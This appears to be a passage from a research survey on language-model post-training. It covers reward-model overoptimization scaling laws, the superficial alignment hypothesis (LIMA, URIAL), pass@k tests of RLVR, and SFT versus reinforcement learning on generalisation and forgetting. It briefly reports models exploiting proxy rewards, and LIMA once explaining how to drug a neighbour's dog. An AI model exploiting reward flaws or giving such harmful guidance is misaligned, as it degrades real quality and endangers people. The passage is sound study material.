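Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for thousands of new human judgments. In place of human judges, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

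They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty). The α term describes the early improvement, and the β term describes the growing damage. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the score would rise by 1.25 at d = 2.5 and fall back to its starting value at d = 5. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted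 results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did hardly better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

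Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that, like DPO, train directly on preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates followed the same formula as for reinforcement learning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

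$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks making the answers worse. More data helps, but slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, and its square root by only about 22%. The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, which is too pessimistic for a reward model that generalises. The formula still fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model replaced the human judge and trained reward models served as proxies.

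Developers can watch for over-optimisation as they train. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other as a check. The scores from the two reward models rose together for about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. This check can catch errors peculiar to one reward model, but both halves came from the same crowdworkers, so it can't catch mistakes those workers failed to notice.

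## Experiments on how much the training adds

People clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but we can't infer from this how much InstructGPT learned from post-training, which could have improved its answers by adding new abilities or by making existing ones easier to access. To separate these effects, researchers have reduced post-training to almost nothing, and have given base models hundreds of attempts at the same problem.

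### A thousand examples, or only a prompt

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for that later training. The team fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without any RLHF. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 in a uniform, helpful tone.

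Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer on most prompts. The researchers also read some answers closely and found that LIMA failed on 6 of 50 random prompts and on 4 of 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data.

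None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one turn, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so the base model must already have had most of that ability. In a separate test on a smaller model, training on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the model, but more varied prompts and better answers did.

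LIMA was less reliable than a commercial product. It responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts, and it told one user how to drug a neighbour's dog.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did without training altogether, but first they measured how far tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had a tuned version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the base model would have ranked each token at that point in the answer. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were openings, connecting words and refusals, such as "Here", "However" and "sorry", while names and facts mostly stayed the same.

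This method makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was always continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. Even a small number of changes can be hard to get right. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves but be unable to identify which moves it should change.

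Lin's team then wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens with a general description of a good assistant and three sample answers. AI judges rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | With a bare template | With URIAL | Tuned by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
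| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt worked slightly better than the developers' own tuning. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI found that people preferred InstructGPT to a well-prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. Better base models probably explain part of the change. The use of AI judges may also explain some of it, because they tend to reward formatting, and the researchers wrote URIAL's sample answers to resemble ChatGPT's, with numbered lists and a friendly summary. However, people who compared some of the answers broadly agreed with the AI judges. The open models remained weak at mathematics and code with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still need tuning.

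### Instruction following as a side effect

Even a prompt like URIAL includes instructions paired with answers. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model needs such pairs at all. They fine-tuned two base models with 7 billion parameters on the answers from the LIMA dataset, leaving the instructions blank. They also tried training on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from their titles. An AI judge compared each resulting model with the same base model fine-tuned on the full LIMA dataset. After a correction for answer length, a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

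| What the model was given | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | – |

The models trained only on answers did nearly as well as the fully tuned ones, although their training never paired an answer with a request. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's answers begin by restating the question, which could show a model what the answer is responding to, and removing these restatements made almost no difference.

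The researchers suspected that base models already know which answer belongs to which instruction, and tested this by ranking responses. They took two instructions at random, each with its own response, and checked whether the model gave the first instruction's response a higher probability than the second's:

$$p(\text{own response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p(\text{other response} \mid \text{instruction})$$

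The base version of Llama 2 passed 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%, so tuning did not improve this ability in either model. A base model can pass the test and still be useless, because both responses may be far less probable than some other continuation, such as a second question. Training on answers alone makes answers in general more likely, and the model's existing ranking then picks out a suitable one.

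The narrow tasks are harder to explain in this way, because a poem is a bad answer to most requests, yet a model trained only on poems could write a biography when asked. The model trained on mathematics problems also gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, but tended to end them with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The exception was the model trained on chess games, which answered almost every prompt with another game. Hewitt's team suspects this is because games begin with one of very few moves, so the model learned to start with one of those moves whatever the prompt.

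The last row of the table involved no training. The researchers multiplied the base model's token probabilities by factors from three simple rules. The first made the end token more likely as the answer grew longer, the second raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and the third penalised tokens already used. (RLHF's reweighting formula has the same form, with rewards in place of rules.) Leaving out any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%. The rules contain no information about kickball or the history of Broadway, so the content of the answers must have come from pretraining.

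A win rate of 24% is still low, and the opponent was only a small model tuned on about 1,000 examples. Hewitt and colleagues published three answers from the rule-based model and considered one of them good. These experiments show that a base model needs very little to start answering requests, but not that it will answer them well. A model that a company fine-tunes for one job may also follow all sorts of other instructions, so the researchers advise testing it as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

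### Learning the style without the ability

Most of this evidence comes from human or AI judges, who can miss errors in a confident answer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on a broad mix of tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, these models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. When asked to compare two machine learning algorithms, one model copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer but got nearly all the facts wrong.

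This undermines LIMA's evidence but fits the hypothesis quite well. The models learned a style from the new data and hardly any knowledge, and a larger base model helped much more than additional ChatGPT answers. But when the team trained a model on about 6,000 factual questions like those in one of the tests, its score on that test rose sharply. This counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, since fine-tuning could improve a particular ability if the data concentrated on it.

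Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, made this objection more systematically. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant b differs between models and tasks. If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Under such a law, returns diminish but don't suddenly stop after the first thousand examples. The law must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

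Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling.

In a direct comparison, researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new mathematics problems of the same type, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. GPT-4o, judging with the same instructions as in the LIMA study, nevertheless preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. The judge preferred chatty answers to correct ones so often that the win rate here is almost useless as a measure of mathematical ability.

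### Measuring the missing information

The two sides partly disagree about what the hypothesis claims. Raghavendra's results refute it if it means that a thousand examples bring a model to its best possible performance on every task, but not if it means only that most of the information needed for a task is already in the base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the second reading measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

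They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. Without a language model, a program that solves word problems in school mathematics would have to be enormous, since it must handle both English and arithmetic. With a model available, the program can be much shorter:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

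Here T is the task, δ is the target score and θ is the model's parameters. P_θ is a program that may use the model, and its length is measured in bits, not counting the model itself. The hypothesis is then that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the exact minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs and recorded the best. Each program contained a prompt, compressed training examples with instructions to fine-tune on them, or a small set of extra parameters. This makes URIAL and LIMA comparable, because URIAL's prompt and LIMA's thousand examples are both information added to the model.

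The programs were very short. The pretrained models alone scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The model's pretraining data, by comparison, ran to terabytes. Even the largest programs the team tried did little better than 78.4%, and the researchers suggest that reaching the highest scores may take considerably more information. On this account, a model can improve steadily with more data, as Raghavendra and colleagues found, even if it had most of what it needed from the start.

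The same measurements show why developers use post-training. To get the best score it could reach from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3, the team needed a program of about 625 kilobytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for instruction following. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed about 6 gigabytes for mathematics. After post-training, performance was at least as high, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made hardly any difference. The required size had fallen by a factor of hundreds to millions. A user can type 1.25 kilobytes, or roughly 200 words, but can't supply megabytes of training data with every request. Post-training stores that information in the model once for all users.

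Part of this reduction may be specific to the tests, because the developers of both models had included training data for these mathematics and instruction-following tests in post-training. Vergara-Browne's team repeated the measurements on two other tasks to separate out this effect. A more basic problem is that the team deliberately left open how short a program must be, and how high it must score, for a task to count as superficial. Their definition is much clearer than the original but also harder to refute, since almost any result fits some choice of length and score.

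### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

Few companies have published comparisons of a leading model before and after post-training, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes one. On the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%, so RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's ability to answer these questions. OpenAI did not draw the same conclusion for written answers, because its way of collecting them favoured a model that follows instructions.

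Post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration, which is the match between its confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. GPT-4 was close to this before post-training and much further from it afterwards.

The two results are compatible. Suppose the base model gives one option a probability of 70% and another 30%, and training raises the first to 95%. The model still picks the same option, so its exam score doesn't change, but it is now overconfident. A reward for good answers can cause this shift because it favours the better answer regardless of how often that answer is right.

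Current post-training is often designed to improve exam-like skills directly, so an average that barely moved in 2023 is a poor guide to its effects. In experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the best mathematics score they could get from SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it.

### Does reinforcement learning on checkable problems add ability?

Much of this newer training is RLVR. It clearly raises scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems that its base model could not.

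Researchers usually approach this with a measure called pass@k. The model attempts each problem k times, and a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If the chance of success on a single attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

On a hypothetical test with two problems, suppose the base model solves each 2% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both and averages over 99%, while the trained model cannot score above 50%.

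Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. Some trained models had a lead of nearly 30% that disappeared as the number of attempts grew. The range of problems a model could solve also tended to shrink as RLVR continued.

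A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved, at least one of its solutions was sound. The team concluded that RLVR makes a model find its good solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. Six different algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, however, widened the range of problems that the model could solve.

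The pass@k results are strong evidence that these base models had more ability than their ordinary scores suggested, but weaker evidence about where that ability came from. Many of the models were versions of Qwen, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list among the models whose pretraining included instruction data. Some of their seemingly untrained ability may therefore come from material that other developers would use in post-training. Pass@k also has little to do with ordinary use, except where the user can check many answers automatically, as a programmer with good tests might.

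The main reply has been that the RLVR in these experiments was too short or too easy. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, as a case where new abilities seem to emerge when training continues on challenging problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues similarly for a curriculum, a planned order of training problems.

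Krishnamurthy's team wanted to know exactly which methods a model had before reinforcement learning began. That is impossible with ordinary mathematics problems, so they invented a form of arithmetic with 11 numbers, in which each problem assigned the numbers new symbols. The model had to find either the result of several operations on a given starting number or the starting number that led to a given result. The researchers used SFT to teach copies of a small Qwen model to work forwards, to work backwards, or to do either at random. The SFT problems had two to five steps, and the reinforcement learning problems that followed had six to nine. The table gives accuracy on new problems with six to nine steps.

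| Methods taught by SFT | Problem type | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | Find the start | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Backwards only | Find the result | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Forwards only | Find the start | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Forwards only | Find the result | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Both | Find the start | 27.1% | 94.1% |
| Both | Find the result | 64.3% | 97.1% |

A model that knew both methods learned to match the method to the problem within about 40 training steps. Models also became more reliable at the methods they already knew, but only when reinforcement learning used harder problems than SFT had. No model that knew only one method discovered the other, even though half of the training problems called for it.

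Another experiment chained several problems, so that each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five if the SFT data had included chains of two. Without any chains in the SFT data, the model did not improve, although it could solve the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one artificial task for at most 1,000 steps, so the model's failure to find new methods may not carry over to longer training or larger models.

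### Where elicitation ends and learning begins

Some of the effect of post-training is elicitation, which means bringing out what the base model could already do. The evidence for this is very good for answering a request instead of continuing it, holding a conversation and using an assistant's general tone. A few examples, a prompt or even training on poems can produce these behaviors, and base models match responses to instructions as well as tuned models do. The facts in an answer also come mostly from pretraining, although fine-tuning on a narrow subject can improve them.

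Reasoning over many steps is harder to classify. In Krishnamurthy's experiment, reinforcement learning raised the backwards-only model from 39% to 96% on the problems that suited its method. If we treat these as problems of seven equally difficult steps, the chance of getting each step right rose from about 87% to 99.4%. This looks like an improvement in a skill the model already had, and its effect grows with the number of steps. On a problem of 100 such steps, the original model would succeed about once in 700,000 attempts and the trained one more than half the time. In a pass@k test with a few hundred attempts, only the trained model would solve the problem, even though it had learned no new method. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but it does for anyone who wants the problem solved.

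Learning is clearest when training supplies a method that the model lacked, as SFT did in the arithmetic experiment and distillation did in the work of Yue and colleagues. Researchers have not settled whether reinforcement learning can discover such methods without examples. The negative results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. Leading developers now appear to spend a large share of their computing on post-training, so these results do not establish a limit for the strongest current models.

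## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Most assistants are trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so developers want to know which generalises better to new tasks and which does more damage to existing abilities. The best-known comparisons favour reinforcement learning, but they usually varied several factors at once. Most also used checkable rewards, as in RLVR, so they provide little direct evidence about training on human feedback.

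### Human feedback on near and far material

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used human preferences. They trained LLaMA 7B, a small Meta base model, to summarise Reddit posts, and also tested versions of it that other researchers had tuned to follow instructions. In both cases they compared the model after SFT with the same model after further training by RLHF. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The generalisation gap is the win rate on familiar material minus the win rate on new material, so a small gap means the model did almost as well on new material.

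For summaries, the new material was news articles. For instructions, there were two new test sets. The one more similar to the training data was drawn from public collections of requests, and in the less similar one, each request had several linked steps. One request was to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today.

RLHF had the higher win rate on all of these sets. Its generalisation gap was about the same as supervised fine-tuning's on news and the near instructions, and clearly smaller only on the far instructions. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, RLHF's lead was about 3.5 percentage points larger on the near instructions than on the familiar ones. RLHF's advantage on new material was therefore mostly the advantage it already had on familiar material.

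The team also compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on 25 inputs from each summary set. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's summary to the reference.

| Material | Judge | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | GPT-4 | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit posts | People | 40% | 48% |
| News articles | GPT-4 | 8% | 24% |
| News articles | People | 30% | 30% |

GPT-4's judgments gave RLHF a large advantage on news, where human judgments showed none. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on the size of GPT-4's preferences.

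RLHF also had additional training data, since its reward model for summaries was trained on human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. To measure the reward model's contribution separately, the team tried best-of-n, in which the reward model chose from 16 of the SFT model's answers. Best-of-n did better than RLHF on summaries but worse on instructions, so at least some of the benefit came from the human comparisons rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

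### Less varied answers

RLHF made models' summaries less varied, a drawback that win rates don't measure. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the 16 differed. They repeated this with OPT, another family of Meta models, for which they published exact figures. In the 6.7-billion-parameter version, a score for the variety of word sequences fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and a score for differences in meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Someone who asked the RLHF model to try again would have got nearly the same summary.

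Summaries of different posts stayed about as varied as before in this model, and both methods scored 0.87 and 0.73. In LLaMA 7B and the smallest OPT model, RLHF reduced this kind of variety too, which suggests that their outputs drifted towards one style regardless of the input. The researchers found no meaningful differences in variety between the instruction-following models, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

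In theory, RLHF should reduce variety somewhat, because the formula for the ideal assistant moves probability towards the answers with the highest reward. A stronger KL penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. But when Kirk's team tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 1.0, stronger penalties gave less varied and generally worse summaries. The team could not explain why RLHF reduced variety so much.

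Low variety matters little to someone who wants one good summary, but a lot to a novelist who wants ten different openings. It also makes repeated attempts less useful, which fits the finding that base models can overtake RLVR-trained ones when both get hundreds of tries.

### Changing the rules of a task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues used two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards with arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt stated the new rule each time. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

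The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for each. A program checked the answers. In the tests shown in the last two rows of the table, the rules stayed the same and only the images changed.

| New condition | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
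| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game with images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, left and right | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, left and right | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game with images, red cards after black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT lowered every score, while reinforcement learning raised them all. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is especially striking because random turns would have scored higher. The model probably kept giving compass directions, as in its training answers, regardless of the prompt's instructions.

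The paper's title overstates these results. Reinforcement learning added only three or four points under the new card values, and the gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. Performance on the new rule improved by 0.48 points with one check per problem, compared with 5.99 points with ten. Reinforcement learning also failed completely without initial SFT, because the base model's output was rambling and contained no answer to score. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the new rule. These results suggest that a moderate amount of SFT helps prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but a large amount on one narrow rule does harm.

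### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether language models that improve at mathematics also improve in other subjects. Among more than 20 published reasoning models, those trained with reinforcement learning usually did, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that needed little reasoning. The models also differed in many other ways, so the team ran its own experiment as well.

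Two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base were trained on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by SFT from worked solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and filtered to those with correct final answers. The other learned by GRPO, with a reward for a correct answer.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
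| Science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following conditions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two methods performed similarly in mathematics, science and planning. They differed sharply on coding and on ordinary language tasks, where SFT made performance much worse. Some of this decline may be due to the form of the answers. HaluEval's questions are yes-or-no, so a score of 2.3% is far below chance and probably means that the model rarely gave an answer the grader could use.

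To summarise results like these, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. For each group of tests, they averaged the relative improvement over the base model, ΔR, and then compared it with the improvement in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

A positive index means that performance outside mathematics improved, but the size of the index can mislead, so the separate scores are a better guide. A second SFT model, trained on answers without long reasoning, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6 for the reinforcement learning model. Yet the SFT model had become worse at coding and medical questions. Its index was so high because its planning score rose from a very low base and because its improvement in mathematics, which the index divides by, was small.

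Huan's team also found that supervised fine-tuning had changed its model's word choices much more than reinforcement learning had, including on tasks unrelated to mathematics. The words that reinforcement learning made more common were often logical connectives such as "But" and "So".

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A model forgets when it loses old abilities while learning a new task. This is different from failing to generalise, because a model can keep everything it knew and still learn nothing useful for other tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor* (2025) offers an explanation for forgetting. A new task usually has many good solutions, and the paper argues that reinforcement learning tends towards the one closest to the starting model. SFT moves towards whatever solution the training data contains, which may be far from the starting model.

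A small example shows why. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 30% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 75% for A and 25% for B. More generally, let p be the starting model's probabilities, P its total probability of a correct answer, and q* the distribution left after discarding wrong answers, so that q*(y) = p(y)/P for every correct answer y. For any other distribution q that gives only correct answers,

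$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{P\,q^*(y)} = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*) - \log P$$

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the closest solution to the starting model. Its distance here is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. Training on an SFT dataset written entirely in style B would produce a model at a distance of −log 0.1, or about 2.30, that answers no more accurately.

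Reinforcement learning approaches q* because it samples the model's own answers and strengthens the correct ones in proportion to how often they already occur. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 or 0 and under certain conditions, this process ends at the closest solution even without a KL penalty. One condition is that the set of distributions the model can represent is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Neural networks don't generally meet this condition, so the theorem is only a guide to how they behave.

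#### The fit and the experiments

The team first compared the methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already gone through post-training. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They made dozens of versions with different settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on tests of existing abilities, such as general knowledge and coding, while SFT lowered them, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

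They then looked for a measurement that would predict the amount of forgetting under either method. The best one was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π on prompts x from the new task τ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)) \right]$$

This is convenient because it needs no data from the old tasks. To test it thoroughly, the team used a small network that recognised handwritten digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a label for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence fitted the forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with at most 0.58 for measures of how far the network's parameters had moved. The KL curve fitted less closely in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

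The theorem is about minimising the divergence of the trained model from the starting one, but the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence of the starting model from the trained one. In the digit experiment, the theorem's version predicted forgetting almost as well (0.93), so the mismatch is more a gap in the argument than a contradiction.

If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, SFT should cause little forgetting when its training answers are close to that model. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which set of correct labels was closest, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning.

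Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, and it usually also makes the wrong ones less likely. To find out which of these two features keeps the distance small, Shenfeld and colleagues ran another experiment on the chemistry questions. They compared four methods, covering every combination of with and without each feature.

| | Answers from the model itself | Answers from elsewhere |
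|---|---|---|
| Learns from correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Also pushes down wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, behaved like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers as DPO does, behaved like SFT. The results therefore depended on where the answers came from and hardly at all on how the method treated wrong ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion across several tasks and model families. It also found that sampling new answers only at the start of each pass through the data preserved much of the benefit, so the answers need not always come from the model's latest version.

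Nobody has yet explained why a larger change in a model's behavior on a new task should damage its old abilities. Shenfeld's team also did not test models as large as those leading companies use.

### Longer training and better data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped SFT too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the base model Huan's team used, on about 20,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B again wrote the answers, with long reasoning, and a program removed those with wrong results.

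After one epoch, or pass through the data, their results were similar to those of Huan's team. Mathematics improved a great deal, other reasoning improved little and instruction following got worse. When they continued training to eight epochs, scores in coding, science and instruction following recovered and ended above the base model's. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%.

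The length of the answers changed in a corresponding way. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and kept trying approaches that didn't work. Later, it checked its work more and wrote less. It seems to have learned the style of careful reasoning before it could use that reasoning effectively.

Eight epochs also mean eight times as many training steps, so the team compared two runs of 640 steps each. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave scores of 59.9% in science and 51.7% in coding, while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8% and 45.4%. Repetition therefore helped more than variety, at least for long answers that are hard to learn. But 16 epochs with a high, constant learning rate (the size of each parameter update) lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics.

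The two teams got quite different scores for the same base model on some tests. On HaluEval, for example, Huan's team measured 35.7% and Ren's measured 54.7%. Scores from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly, but Ren's one-epoch and eight-epoch results can be compared with each other, and they show that the length of training explains at least part of the failure.

#### What the examples contain

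Training for longer did not make up for bad data. Ren and colleagues trained more copies of the model for eight epochs on other datasets, and the results varied widely.

| Training data | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Checked answers with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same answers without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
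| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The human solutions to the same problems often left out steps, and training on them made the model worse at all four, even mathematics. A researcher who used only this dataset would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

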